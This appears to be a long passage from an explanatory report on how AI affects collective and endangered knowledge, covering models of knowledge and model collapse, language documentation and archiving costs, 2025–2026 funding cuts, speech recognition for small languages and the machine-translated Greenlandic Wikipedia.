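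Compulsory training can provide some of the same protection. Where training is mandatory, AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it, according to *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model by the Stone Center, the MIT centre that published it. A trade with a required apprenticeship has this protection, but a village's knowledge of edible plants usually doesn't.

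Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, calculated how many people would keep learning if the others could ask an AI system. Le starts from Rogers' paradox, a 1988 result about how culture spreads. Copying takes less effort than finding things out, so more people copy, until so many hold outdated answers that people do no better by copying than by learning.

In Le's version, a correct answer has a value of 1, and the effort of finding it out subtracts *c*. Asking the AI system takes almost no effort, but the system learns from what people write, including answers copied from it. People switch to whichever option leaves them better off. The share choosing each option stops changing when a share 1 − *c* of the system's answers is correct, because asking and learning are then equally worthwhile. If *u* is the share of facts that change between one version of the system and the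 next, and people copy answers faithfully, the share who still learn for themselves is *u*(1 − *c*)/(*c*(1 − *u*)). With *c* at 0.3 and *u* at 0.05, this is 12 per cent of people, and on average everyone is exactly as well off as if the AI system did not exist.

A tradition that takes years to learn would have a much higher *c*. With *c* at 0.8, Le's formula implies that the AI system would be right 20 per cent of the time and that 1.3 per cent of people would go on learning. In a community of a hundred, that is about one person on average. The formula describes large populations, and in a community this small the number of learners would sometimes fall to zero.

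Le also assumes that people can tell which option has the higher payoff. Someone who asks about a remedy may never find out that the answer was wrong, and so keep asking when they should have learned. The payoffs are no longer equal if learning is harder for some people than for others, and those who find it harder gain from the AI system. Le checked these results by simulation but did not test them with real users.

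### Blurring, checking and variety

In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, moderately accurate AI advice can make people better off, but very accurate advice makes them worse off. They suggest that regulators could add random error to the advice so that people keep a reason to learn. A regulator would first block AI advice completely until general knowledge recovers, then allow it back with a permanent cap on its accuracy. For very large islands, the best cap approaches 1/α of the accuracy that causes general knowledge to collapse completely, or 83 per cent of it if α is 1.2.

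The temporary ban can save only a community that would recover if AI disappeared. The proof holds only if general knowledge starts above the tipping point that would exist without AI advice. Many endangered traditions were losing learners long before AI, so they may already be below that point. Blurring the advice would also make it worse on purpose, and some farmers could lose a crop as a result. Robbins objects that humans did not solve the problem of feeding dependants "by garbling the food supply to force children to forage".

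Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, doubt that any developer would weaken its own product by limiting its accuracy, and think such limits would need international agreement. They see more hope in rules for particular professions, usage warnings like those on medicines and, above all, better pooling of verified human knowledge.

Le's preferred remedy is to make AI answers easy to check. In his model, checkers ask the AI system, test its answer and, if it is wrong, find the right one themselves, so what they write is correct. When *c* is 0.3 and checking takes 0.05 off a person's payoff, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93. For a tradition, checking might mean following a link to an archive or asking an elder. Few people follow such links now, if the browsing records described earlier are typical.

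Having many different AI systems might also help. A single system that learns from its own output suffers model collapse, a loss of quality and variety that affects rare material first. Le trained a simple word-prediction program on one book, then trained each new version on text written by the last. After twelve versions, the training text contained only about a fifth of the original rare words. When a tenth of each new training text came from the book, about half of them remained. Keeping only the machine-written text that most resembled human writing left at most 3 per cent. The quality filters described earlier may do similar harm to rare practices.

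Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared one model with groups of 2, 4 and 16. They split a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among the models in each group. In every round, the models wrote new text, which the researchers shuffled and shared out as training material for the next round. They then measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but a group of four did best over all ten. The group of 16 started badly but improved. Having several models helped more when the models were larger and there was more text.

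This is encouraging for the idea of communities having their own AI models, but the experiment was a long way from that. Each model was trained on a random share of the text, so they all covered a bit of everything, whereas a community's model would contain knowledge that no other model had. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the test measured how well they predicted text, not whether people learned more.

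### What researchers have measured

Nobody has measured how sharply people cut back on learning when AI answers their questions, although the collapse result depends on it. Kallel and El Louadi expect large differences between fields. Doctors and lawyers keep learning because of licences, legal liability and reputation, while people who learn something only to get a job done may stop quickly. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing how much early and late adopters of AI contribute to shared knowledge, using a design similar to the test for lost learners outlined earlier. These contributions would be difficult to count in a small tradition, where people share much of their knowledge in conversation.

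Kallel and El Louadi also object that the main model assumes AI produces no new knowledge, although AI systems have predicted protein structures and produced new results in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues' extension for AI-generated knowledge partly answers this objection. But as they point out, the method works best where a computer can check the result. People can only test a lost mortar recipe by building with it.

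History also gives some reason to doubt that reliance on AI will make a tradition disappear. Kallel and El Louadi recall that Socrates feared writing would weaken memory, and that people had similar fears about printing and the internet. Knowledge as a whole still kept growing. This is less reassuring for small traditions, because many disappeared during the same centuries, as the counts of lost languages suggest.

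Each available measurement covers only part of the process. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a study in which Qiu and colleagues examined records of how people used GPT models. Diversity dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower, as one would expect if people and AI systems were narrowing each other's ideas, but in some periods it increased. Stack Overflow's decline is consistent with people sharing less of what they learn, but Kallel and El Louadi warn that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company documents. They conclude that nobody has documented a collapse across a whole society.

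The closest measurement of lost learners comes from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven Stack Exchange communities by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University. After ChatGPT's launch, the share of newcomers still active a year after joining fell by nearly half in the communities whose questions AI answers best, while the number of committed regulars barely changed.

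Some of those newcomers probably left the website but kept learning the subject with an AI system. But if apprentices left a craft in the same way, the number of skilled makers would stay steady for years, until they began to retire, so counting makers would not reveal the problem in time.

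## How is a living tradition recorded and kept?

When few knowledge holders remain, communities and researchers usually try to record them. Linguists have the most settled procedure, called language documentation. They record people speaking in many situations, transcribe and translate what they said, and deposit everything in an archive. People who document songs, plant knowledge or crafts follow much the same steps. Early mistakes are often permanent, because nobody can question an elder who has died.

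### Consent and the choice of what to record

A community first has to decide whether it wants a recording project and why, and it may need to find out who can still teach. *Startling and Depressing* (Murray, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Kimberly Snake, language lead at the Association of Iroquois and Allied Indians in Canada, told its general assembly that the low number of highly proficient speakers was "startling" and "depressing". She wants people to use their languages every day. A community with that aim might record ordinary conversation, which teachers can use in lessons, before it records ceremonial speech.

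The international standard is free, prior and informed consent, meaning that a people agrees without pressure, before the work starts and with full knowledge of what it involves. Each speaker also has to agree individually. It can be unclear who has the right to consent, because an elected council may represent a village while a particular song belongs to one family. Consent usually fails when speakers sign a single broad form on the first day, before they know what they will say. Someone who signed a form in 1975 also could not have known about AI training. A careful recordist plays the recording back, asks for consent again, and asks who should decide about the recording after the speaker's death.

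Researchers who choose for themselves what to record tend to record what they study. For example, the University of Texas at Austin's Archive of the Indigenous Languages of Latin America (AILLA) has little on South Bolivian Quechua, a language with over two million speakers. Its Mayan recordings cluster in the Guatemalan highlands and Chiapas, where its depositors did their fieldwork, according to the university's *What the Maps Reveal*.

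Stories and word lists are easy to record because one person can sit at a microphone. But people also share knowledge when they argue about when to plant or when a batch of mortar fails, and nobody thinks to put that knowledge in a story. Recordists may also be tempted to leave out speech that mixes languages, although people often talk that way now. *Not always about you* (2022) describes a speech community, which it calls Coyote, with about 16 hours of recordings. Only six hours are stories told entirely in the community's language, and much of the rest switches to and from English.

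### Making the recordings

A digital recorder can save sound in full, as a WAV file, or in compressed form, as an MP3. An MP3 is roughly a tenth of the size because the software permanently discards detail that most listeners would not notice, but a linguist may later need that detail to measure a faint consonant. At a common professional setting (48,000 samples a second, three bytes per sample, two channels), an hour of uncompressed sound takes up about 1.04 gigabytes, and 100 hours about 104. The Endangered Languages Archive (ELAR) in Berlin has a special procedure for deposits of more than 100 gigabytes, according to Recherche Data Gouv's *Endangered Languages Archive (ELAR)*.

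Video needs far more storage space than audio but can save time later, because transcribers can see who is speaking and what the speaker is pointing at. Anthony Jukes, who works on a language of Indonesia, found that his transcribers kept leaving sound-only recordings until last, according to *How long is a piece of string?* (2010), a blog post from PARADISEC, an Australian archive that specialises in the Pacific.

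Many failures at this stage are mundane. A radio in the next room can make a conversation impossible to transcribe, and the only copy of a recording can be lost when a laptop is stolen. Six months after an interview, nobody may remember what is in a file called "interview 2 final". The linguist Nick Thieberger recommends choosing a system of file names for fieldwork (Thieberger, in *The Pacific and Regional Archive for Digital Sources in Endangered Cultures*).

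### A time budget for 100 hours of speech

Transcription takes far longer than recording. PARADISEC's rule of thumb is that an experienced transcriber who speaks the language fluently needs at least 10 hours for an hour of monologue and 15 for an hour of conversation. A rough draft plus checking commonly takes 15 hours for monologue and 30 for conversation. If the team also translates, the total often reaches 50 hours.

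The best measurement of transcription labour comes from Mali. In *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025) had ten people correct machine-made drafts of 53.6 hours of Bambara speech. The transcribers worked at home for 25 days, with power cuts and poor internet, and the researchers report that each recorded hour took 36 hours of labour. Three of the transcribers then worked for a day in a supervised office, where each recorded hour took 30 hours. Everyone who answered the researchers' survey had a university degree, but two-thirds had studied written Bambara for less than three years, because Malian schools teach in French.

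The table applies these ratios to 100 hours of recordings, split into 60 hours of monologue and 40 of conversation where the two take different amounts of time. A working year is 1,600 hours. The figures for English and for unwritten languages also come from Diarra and colleagues, who took them from earlier work.

| Task | Hours of work per recorded hour | Hours of work for 100 hours | Years for one person |
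|---|---|---|---|
| Professional transcription of English | 3–6 | 300–600 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Fluent transcriber, one pass | 10 or 15 | 1,200 | 0.8 |
| Fluent transcriber, with checking | 15 or 30 | 2,100 | 1.3 |
| Correcting machine drafts of Bambara at home | 36 | 3,600 | 2.3 |
| Transcription and translation | 50 | 5,000 | 3.1 |
| Trained linguist writing an unwritten language sound by sound | 30–120 | 3,000–12,000 | 1.9–7.5 |

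Other published figures are similar. *Breaking the Transcription Bottleneck* (2025) gives up to 50 hours per recorded hour for a newly documented language, and *Automatic Speech Recognition for Supporting Endangered Language Documentation* (2021) gives 40 for a transcript of words and 60 for one of individual sounds. Estimates for closely related varieties can differ severalfold. The linguist Tony Woodbury told PARADISEC that trained speakers of one variety of Chatino, a group of languages in Mexico, need 6 to 12 hours per recorded hour of clear monologue. *Deploying Technology to Save Endangered Languages* (2019) gives 30 hours for a native Chatino speaker. The higher figure may reflect harder recordings or include work other than transcription. The variety Woodbury described has 20 distinct tones, so even a fluent listener has to work slowly.

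Translation often goes through a third language. Ordinary Working Grammarian (2019), a linguist's blog, describes translating a Sasi recording of how to make local beer, with each segment translated first into Setswana and then into English. The recording lasted 1 minute 35 seconds, and the work took about an hour and a half, or about 57 times as long. Speakers often explained a phrase instead of translating it.

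The table underestimates the years needed, because few people can transcribe all day. One of PARADISEC's colleagues found that 60 to 90 minutes at a stretch was hard for everyone involved. Someone who transcribes four hours a day, 200 days a year, would need more than six years for the 5,000 hours. The Coyote community took five years to record and transcribe its 16 hours, and at that pace 100 hours would take 31 years.

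The usual failure is therefore to raise money for recording and have none left for transcription. A project with 100 hours of recordings could choose 20 of them for full transcription and translation, which would take about 1,000 hours of work. For each of the other 80, a speaker could record a short summary in a more widely known language, which would take perhaps two hours and bring the total to about 1,160. Someone could transcribe the rest later, but only while somebody still understands the language, so it makes sense to have a fluent speaker also repeat the hardest passages slowly into a second recorder.

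### Metadata, deposit and access

Metadata records who is speaking in an archived item, where and when, in what language, and under what conditions others may use it. Recordists should write it down on the day of the recording, in a spreadsheet or a program such as Lameta. Grandchildren search an archive by name, but a speaker who criticises a local official may not want to be named. The archive PARADISEC lets a depositor hide all of an item's metadata from the public and show it only to chosen people.

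A recording may be almost useless without metadata, and the handwriting on a tape case is sometimes the only clue to who is speaking. MIT Libraries recently digitised nearly 600 hours of the linguist Kenneth Hale's tapes, which date from the 1950s to the 1970s and include more than 80 languages and dialects. Staff also made nearly 4,000 images of the tape cases, according to MIT Libraries' *Libraries Digitize Indigenous Language Recordings*.

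Researchers often keep recordings for decades before depositing them. For AILLA's 33 Mayan languages, the average gap between the earliest recording and the earliest deposit is about 42 years. That overstates how long a typical recording waited, because the figure uses only the oldest item in each language and AILLA did not exist until 2000. Still, any of those collections could have been lost in a house clearance before being deposited. A survey of at-risk oral history collections in Victoria, Australia, received reports of over 9,000 interviews between May and September 2025, according to ARDC's *Latest Updates from the HASS and Indigenous Research Data Commons* (2025).

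Material deposited at PARADISEC can be online the same day. The depositor fills in a form with the access conditions, completes the metadata and uploads the files. Software then checks each file and makes an archival copy and a smaller one for users, such as a WAV and an MP3. Thieberger credits this automation with keeping the archive running on very little money. AILLA runs a free online course on preparing materials for any archive, as SSILA's *AILLA Launches Free Online Course on Archiving* describes.

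ELAR's *How to use the archive* describes three levels of access. Anyone can open some files, registered users can open others, and the rest are for people who have requested and received permission. Users must agree to use the files only for non-commercial private research or education, and any other use needs written agreement from the collection's steward and other rights holders.

About a quarter of AILLA's Mayan items are closed to the public. Tzotzil and Ixil account for about two-thirds of these, while nearly all of the Ch'orti' recordings are open. Items are closed for reasons ranging from a community's wishes to a researcher's embargo, so the share of closed items is a poor measure of how secret a tradition is.

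Access commonly fails when the only person able to change a collection's conditions dies or stops answering letters. ELAR gives each collection a steward to reduce this risk, and anyone can ask the archive to review or withdraw an item. Open recordings can also be hard to reach. Brazilians struggled to use AILLA's website, which had no Portuguese version until the recent rebuilding described in University of Texas Libraries' *Archive of the Indigenous Languages of Latin America (AILLA) Launches Revitalized Platform*. TexLibris, the university's library blog, describes how a student travelled to Oaxaca to teach people in Chatino communities to use the archive.

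### Copies and changes of format

Magnetic tape decays, and the machines that play it are disappearing. PARADISEC has warned that most analogue tapes would not last beyond 2025. Its technicians bake damp tapes at a low temperature to dry them, and in 2025 one of them built a machine to lubricate cassettes. The work is inexpensive by research standards. In 2023, the archive used a grant of 5,000 US dollars to digitise 120 tapes from the Yap State Archives in Micronesia, at about 42 dollars a tape. At that rate, digitising the more than 600 tapes still waiting at the Solomon Islands National Museum would cost about 25,000 dollars, though the grant may not have covered staff time.

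An archive also has to store several copies of its digital files in different places, keep checking them for damage and convert them when software can no longer read the old format. PARADISEC moved its whole collection to new storage in 2023.

Communities can have trouble using the copies that archives return to them. Archives used to send CDs, which can't be played without a working CD drive. Files copied to a hard disk lose their catalogue, and it is hard to find anything in a folder of 400 numbered recordings. PARADISEC now packages the catalogue information with the files. It can put the recordings and catalogue for one place on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card that transmits its own wifi signal, so people nearby can browse the collection without an internet connection.

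### The main archives

The table's information on holdings comes from ELAR's *About*, DELAMAN's *PARADISEC*, the Texas page on AILLA and the Endangered Archives Programme's *Guide for Applicants* (2025).

| Collection | Holdings | Main funding | Who controls access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELAR | Over 550 endangered languages from over 70 countries | Arcadia, a charitable foundation | Depositors and collection stewards |
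| PARADISEC | Over 19,000 hours of audio in over 1,400 languages (2026) | Research grants, with no core funding | Depositors |
| AILLA | 562 languages in 263 collections (2026) | University of Texas and US federal grants | Depositors, under agreements that include communities |
| Endangered Archives Programme | Over 15.5 million images and 35,000 sound files (2025) | Arcadia | British Library, which puts copies online |
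| UNESCO intangible heritage lists | Nearly 800 entries at the end of 2024 | UNESCO's member states | National governments, which make the nominations |
| Mukurtu | No central count | Grants; the software is free | Each community that uses it |

ELAR began in 2002 as the archive for recordings paid for by the Endangered Languages Documentation Programme (ELDP), which has funded over 500 projects, according to ELDP's *Language Endangerment*. The programme moved from London to Berlin in 2021, with 21 million euros from Arcadia over ten years (Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities' *New Berlin Center for the Documentation of Endangered Languages*). ELAR does not promise to keep deposits for any fixed period, but it has a procedure for moving them to another archive if it closes.

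PARADISEC, run jointly by three Australian universities, has the most audio of any collection in the table with a reported figure. It had 3,310 hours in 2012 (PARADISEC (2012)) and now has about 19,000. That averages about 14 hours per language, and some languages must have far less. Transcribing and translating all of it at 50 hours of work per hour of audio would take 950,000 hours, or nearly 600 working years, though part of the collection already has transcripts.

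The British Library's Endangered Archives Programme pays people to digitise existing collections, such as manuscripts and newspapers. It has funded work in over 90 countries and more than a hundred languages and scripts, according to the British Library's *New resources from the Endangered Archives Programme*. It has far fewer sound files than images, so it mainly preserves knowledge that was already written down.

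UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, keeps lists of practices under a 2003 convention. An entry contains a description, photographs and a short film. It publicises the practice and commits the state to supporting it, but the lists do not store a tradition's recordings. Governments must show that the community consents to a nomination. However, only a government can nominate, so a people in conflict with its state has little chance of an entry.

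Mukurtu is software that communities use to build their own archives. Kimberly Christen, now at Washington State University, and colleagues developed it with the Warumungu people of Tennant Creek in central Australia. A community can set access rules that match its customs, such as letting only women or only one family hear a recording. Running its own archive gives a community the most control, but someone there has to keep the system running and backed up after grant funding ends.

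### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that had helped fund AILLA and many tribal archives, cancelled more than 1,400 grants. ACLS's *Federal judge rules to restore National Endowment of the Arts funding* (2026) calls this the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history.

Justin Fox, who worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office, testified that he had fed project descriptions to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). For a grant to the Alaska Native Language Center, ChatGPT answered yes because the centre works on Indigenous languages, according to McCain's *From preservation to purge, AI cuts language center funding*.

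The cuts stopped work at several of the steps described above. OPB's *Trump administration makes major cuts to Native American boarding school research projects* (2025) reports that an Alaskan project to record and broadcast elders' oral histories lost 30,000 dollars. After the NEH took back 282,000 dollars of a 500,000-dollar grant, staff lost their jobs and about 75,000 digitised pages from Indian boarding schools stayed locked in storage (Buffalo's Fire, *Funding cuts stall boarding school digitization project*, 2025). The Society of American Archivists' *IMLS and NEH Grant Termination Impacts on Tribal Communities* reports that a University of Maryland project to connect Indigenous communities with records about them had about 167,000 dollars left for its final year when its grant was terminated.

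In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the NEH grant terminations were unlawful and unconstitutional and permanently blocked the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). The ruling came thirteen months after the cuts. Restored grants can pay to rehire archivists, but any elders who died in those months can no longer be recorded.

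Other funding is in doubt. In spring 2026 officers of the Linguistic Society of America warned members that leaders of the National Science Foundation, another of AILLA's funders, were moving to close its linguistics and endangered-language programmes. Hall (2026) quotes the warning, which relied on unnamed sources, in *Proposal to Eliminate Linguistics and Endangered Languages from NSF*. The United States, which provides about 8 per cent of UNESCO's budget, will also leave the organisation at the end of December 2026. Arcadia's support for ELAR's grant programme and the British Library's has been steadier, but it leaves two of the largest efforts dependent on one foundation.

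### Teaching new learners

A practice can die out even if an archive keeps every recording of it. A recording of an elder naming plants cannot correct a learner who picks the wrong leaf. It also stays the same while people adapt the practice to new seeds, tools and weather.

Records can sometimes restart a tradition. Wampanoag, a language of Massachusetts, had gone without fluent speakers for over a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird, who studied with Hale at MIT, began to rebuild it in the 1990s from old documents, including a seventeenth-century Bible. Her daughter grew up speaking it. But turning records into lessons takes years. Anna Berge, a linguist at the Alaska Native Language Center, told the UAF Sun Star, in *Alaska Native Language Center exists in name only as languages face extinction*, that she spent 16 years documenting Unangam Tunuu, an Alaskan language, to create teaching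 materials from scratch.

A language nest is a preschool in which fluent speakers, often of the grandparents' generation, use only the endangered language with the children. Māori communities in New Zealand opened the first in 1982, and by 1993 more than 14,000 children attended. But the share of Māori who told the census they could hold an everyday conversation in the language fell from 25 per cent in 2001 to 21 per cent in 2013. Older speakers were dying, and many children went on to schools that taught in English. Nobody knows how far the share would have fallen without the nests. The number of New Zealanders of any background who speak Māori has since grown to about 214,000 in 2023.

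Hawaii copied the idea in 1984, when fewer than 50 children spoke Hawaiian. In 2016 a state report estimated that about 18,600 people spoke it at home. That figure comes from survey answers, and most of these speakers learned Hawaiian as a second language.

Adults can learn a language in master and apprentice pairs, a method that Native Californian activists and the linguist Leanne Hinton developed in the 1990s. A fluent elder and a learner cook, drive or fish together without using English. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, which supports Indigenous languages in British Columbia, funds 300 hours a year for up to three years. American diplomats need roughly 600 to 750 hours of classes to reach working proficiency in the languages closest to English and 2,200 for the hardest, so the full 900 hours will often produce a good conversational speaker who still has much to learn. Few programmes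 test apprentices before and after, and most evaluations rely on interviews.

These programmes have limited time to pass the languages on from fluent speakers. The council's own surveys found that the number of fluent speakers of British Columbia's First Nations languages fell from 4,132 in 2018 to 3,370 in 2022, while the number of learners rose from 13,997 to 17,103. Some of those learners have only a few school lessons a week, which is not enough for them to replace an elder as a speaker.

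Inari Sámi, a language of northern Finland with a few hundred speakers, had a language nest from 1997 but very few speakers aged about 20 to 50 to staff it. In 2009 and 2010, 17 adults spent a year learning the language intensively, partly by fishing, cooking and making things with elders. Several then went to work in nests, schools and the media. This programme comes closest to passing on a knowledge tradition along with its language. The other results count only speakers, so they don't show whether the learners know anything about plants or fishing nets. The Papua New Guinea study described earlier tested students on birds and plant uses, and a similar test would show what knowledge a nest passes on besides the language.

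Teaching can take less labour than documentation. An elder and an apprentice who work together for three years each spend 900 hours, or 1,800 in all. Transcribing and translating 100 hours of speech takes 5,000 hours, which would support nearly three such pairs. But the elder's time is scarce, and a younger speaker can do much of the transcription. A community can save the elder's time by recording some of the pair's sessions, which gives the archive ordinary speech and the apprentice something to review.

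Language programmes also need teachers. In September 2026 the US Bureau of Indian Education awarded 6.5 million dollars to nine language programmes in six states. Part of the money goes to an elementary education degree at Lac Courte Oreilles Ojibwe University in Wisconsin, according to *Federal government awards $6.5M for traditional language programs* (Buffalo's Fire, 2026).

### Does recording distort an oral tradition?

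Some scholars and knowledge holders object that writing down an oral tradition changes it. Albert Lord, who studied epic singers in Yugoslavia, found that they composed each song afresh as they performed, lengthening or shortening it to suit the audience. He argued that once singers came to believe in a single correct text, they memorised it and stopped composing. Transcribers also have to make choices that listeners never did, such as whose dialect to follow in spelling. The Sasi speakers who kept explaining phrases may have been right that a bare translation would mislead.

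Archivists reply that a fixed text is more dangerous when it is the only version. They advise projects to record several tellers, record the same teller on different occasions, and note in the metadata who was performing and for whom. They treat the sound or video as the main record and the transcript as a guide that later listeners can correct. They also point out that the alternative may be no record at all. Some oral traditions were fixed long before anyone recorded them. Reciters of the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, learn them syllable by syllable, and a good recording does little to change that.

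The reply is convincing where a community still has many tellers, since people can hear that the archived version is one among several. Where only one elder is left, the archive may hold a single performance, perhaps shortened because she was tired, and later learners will probably treat it as the standard because they have nothing to compare it with. A recordist can still ask her how her mother told the story and which parts she would leave out for children.

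## Does AI help or harm archives and small languages?

Even several recorded versions of a story can be of little use to learners if nobody has transcribed them. At the rate given earlier, transcribing and translating PARADISEC's recordings would take nearly 600 working years. Speech recognition software could do some of the transcribing. Translation software could help speakers of a small language at a clinic or a government office, but it lets people who don't speak the language publish in it, and some of what they publish is nonsense.

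### How software learns to transcribe a small language

*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a speech recognition system that Meta released in November 2025. It covers more than 1,600 languages, over 500 of which had no speech recognition before.

Its training began with 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts. A program hid short stretches of each recording, and the model learned to pick the sound that belonged in the gap, which taught it a great deal about speech in general. It then learned to match sounds to letters from transcribed recordings. A community can continue this second stage with a few hours of its own transcribed recordings, because the model has to learn only that language's sounds and spelling.

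Engineers usually report the result as a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. In one of Meta's tests, a model that had never been trained on German transcribed "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") as "vas komt als nekstes". Three of the four words are wrong, so the word error rate is 75 per cent. The character error rate applies the same method to letters and spaces. The model's version needs five corrections and the correct sentence has 22 characters, so the character error rate is 23 per cent. Keren and colleagues mostly report character error rates, which look much lower than word error rates.

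They tuned models on 11 languages, each with between five and ten hours of transcribed speech. The table shows character error rates for four of them, using the smallest model:

| Language | Hours of transcribed speech | Before tuning (%) | After tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper Sorbian (Germany) | 9.1 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Aja (Benin and Togo) | 9.5 | 22.0 | 8.1 |
| Igo (Togo) | 7.2 | 44.3 | 18.8 |
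| Eloyi (Nigeria) | 7.6 | 33.5 | 32.5 |

Tuning helped Upper Sorbian, Aja and Igo a great deal and Eloyi hardly at all, so a community cannot know beforehand what its ten hours will achieve. In a second method, which needs no tuning, the user gives the model ten short transcribed recordings along with the new one. On 32 languages kept out of training, this gave an average character error rate of 14.4 per cent, compared with 26.3 per cent for the best model without examples. Half of those languages were widely recorded, such as German, which has close relatives in the training data. A language without such relatives may benefit less.

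The largest model got no more than one character in ten wrong in 78 per cent of 1,570 languages. Most endangered languages are more like the 546 with under ten hours of training data. For those, the average error rate was 18 per cent, and only 36 per cent had a rate below 10 per cent.

The model's accuracy also depends on the kind of recording. One version got 2.9 per cent of characters wrong on an older collection of mostly religious recordings, and 20.3 per cent wrong on the natural, often noisy speech that Meta had paid local partners to record. The two collections cover different languages, which may explain part of the gap. But for 13 languages that the older data already covered, adding natural speech to the training data cut errors on such speech from 39.5 to 11.5 per cent. A community that wants to transcribe elders talking in a kitchen would therefore do better to tune the model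 on kitchen conversations than on someone reading aloud.

### How much work a machine draft saves

A draft transcript has to be accurate to save much work, because even a low character error rate can leave many words to correct. If one character in ten is wrong and the errors fall at random, a five-letter word has a 41 per cent chance of containing an error. An hour of speech at 120 words a minute contains 7,200 words, so about 2,950 would need fixing. At ten seconds each, that takes more than eight hours, and the transcriber also has to listen to the whole recording. A fluent transcriber needs 10 to 15 hours without a draft. With a character error rate of 2 per cent, about 690 words would need fixing, which would take less than two hours. Real errors cluster in difficult passages, so fewer words would be wrong than these estimates suggest.

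The Bambara transcribers described earlier needed at least 30 hours for each hour of recording even with machine drafts, though a team with more practice in writing the language might have been faster. To measure how much time the drafts save, a project would have to have the same transcribers work on similar recordings with and without them.

A rough transcript is more useful for finding recordings. If 41 per cent of five-letter words contain an error, a search for a five-letter plant name will miss 41 per cent of the places where somebody says it. But if a speaker says the name three times in a recording, the search will find at least one of them 93 per cent of the time, assuming the model doesn't repeat the same mistake. It may well do so if the name wasn't in its training data. Names of plants, tools and ceremonies are rare, so the words people are most likely to search an archive for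 appear least often in that data.

A community first needs transcripts to train a model on. Kevin Chan, who works on policy at Meta, told a 2025 meeting that Meta asks its partner language communities for about ten hours of transcribed recordings, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age* (2025). At 15 to 30 hours of careful work per recorded hour, ten hours of recordings would take 150 to 300 hours. At the Coyote community's pace, recording and transcribing them would take about three years.

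A working tool may also fail to reach its users. At the same meeting, Sjur Nørstebø Moshagen, who has worked on language technology for the Sámi languages for 20 years, said that his team cannot install its Sámi spelling checkers in online office programs so that they work as people expect. He blamed ignorance or negligence by the companies that own the programs, not bad intent.

### Translators for tribal languages in India

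In 2025, India's Ministry of Tribal Affairs launched Adi Vaani, a translator for tribal languages including Santali, Bhili, Mundari and Gondi. IMUNA's *UNPFII 2026 Update Brief*, written for students in mock United Nations debates, reports that tribal research institutes and community experts helped collect and check the language data. The brief presents the project as a model of ethical AI and says this involvement ensures respect for cultural knowledge.

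Checking the data is sensible, but a translation tool trained on good data can still make serious mistakes. Nobody appears to have published error rates for Adi Vaani. The ministry hopes people will use it to get health care and government services, and a mistranslated dose could injure a patient. A useful test would give speakers a translated medical instruction and ask them what they would do.

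Moshagen said that AI output in Indigenous and minority languages has so far been mostly bad. He attributed this to a lack of data, community involvement, testing and quality control.

### The end of the Greenlandic Wikipedia

Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers and is Greenland's official language. Eurac Research's *Greenland*, by the minority-rights researcher Mattia Zeba, summarises a 2025 MIT Technology Review investigation into the Greenlandic Wikipedia. People who didn't speak Greenlandic had written much of it with machine translation, leaving grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who didn't speak it.

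In September 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation's volunteer Language Committee decided to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* reproduces the committee's reasons, the first of which was the lack of a community. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and one active administrator was left to find and delete machine-made text, which came first from experimental translators and later from tools such as Google Translate. The committee thought this text could misrepresent the language and harm it. It also said that people in Greenland seemed to have a negative attitude to the project. Any remaining content was to go to the Incubator, where Wikimedia keeps trial editions.

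The site had hardly any Greenlandic writers before AI, so AI did not drive them away. It let outsiders add text faster than one person could remove it. Closing the edition prevents new additions, but crawlers had already copied its pages, and archives such as Common Crawl keep old copies.

Bad text also reaches learners through books. In December 2024, a series of books claiming to teach the Indigenous North American languages Mi'kmaq, Mohawk and Abenaki turned out to be AI-generated and to contain incorrect translations, according to IMUNA. Beginners cannot spot such mistakes, and those who live far from any speaker have nobody to ask. If they memorise a wrong word, a teacher may later have to use lesson time to correct it.

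### Why machine text overwhelms small languages first

Wikipedia can be one of the main sources of online text in a small language, so the next translation system is likely to learn from it. Zeba describes a "doom loop" in which poor translations become training data for new models, which translate poorly too. This is a form of the model collapse described earlier.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that model collapse will do disproportionate harm to communities with little data. Small collections of human text are easier to swamp. A simple example, with invented numbers, shows how much easier. Suppose that somebody adds 10,000 machine-written pages to each of two languages, and that a traditional farming term appears on one in a hundred human-written pages and on none of the machine-written ones:

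| | Large language | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Machine-written pages added | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Machine-written share of the total | 1% | 91% |
| Share of all pages with the farming term | 0.99% | 0.09% |

The term is almost as common as before in the large language but eleven times rarer in the small one, although nobody has deleted any pages that use it. The small language's speakers would have to write another 89,000 pages to bring the machine-written share back down to 10 per cent. Deleting bad pages is far less work, provided somebody can recognise them.

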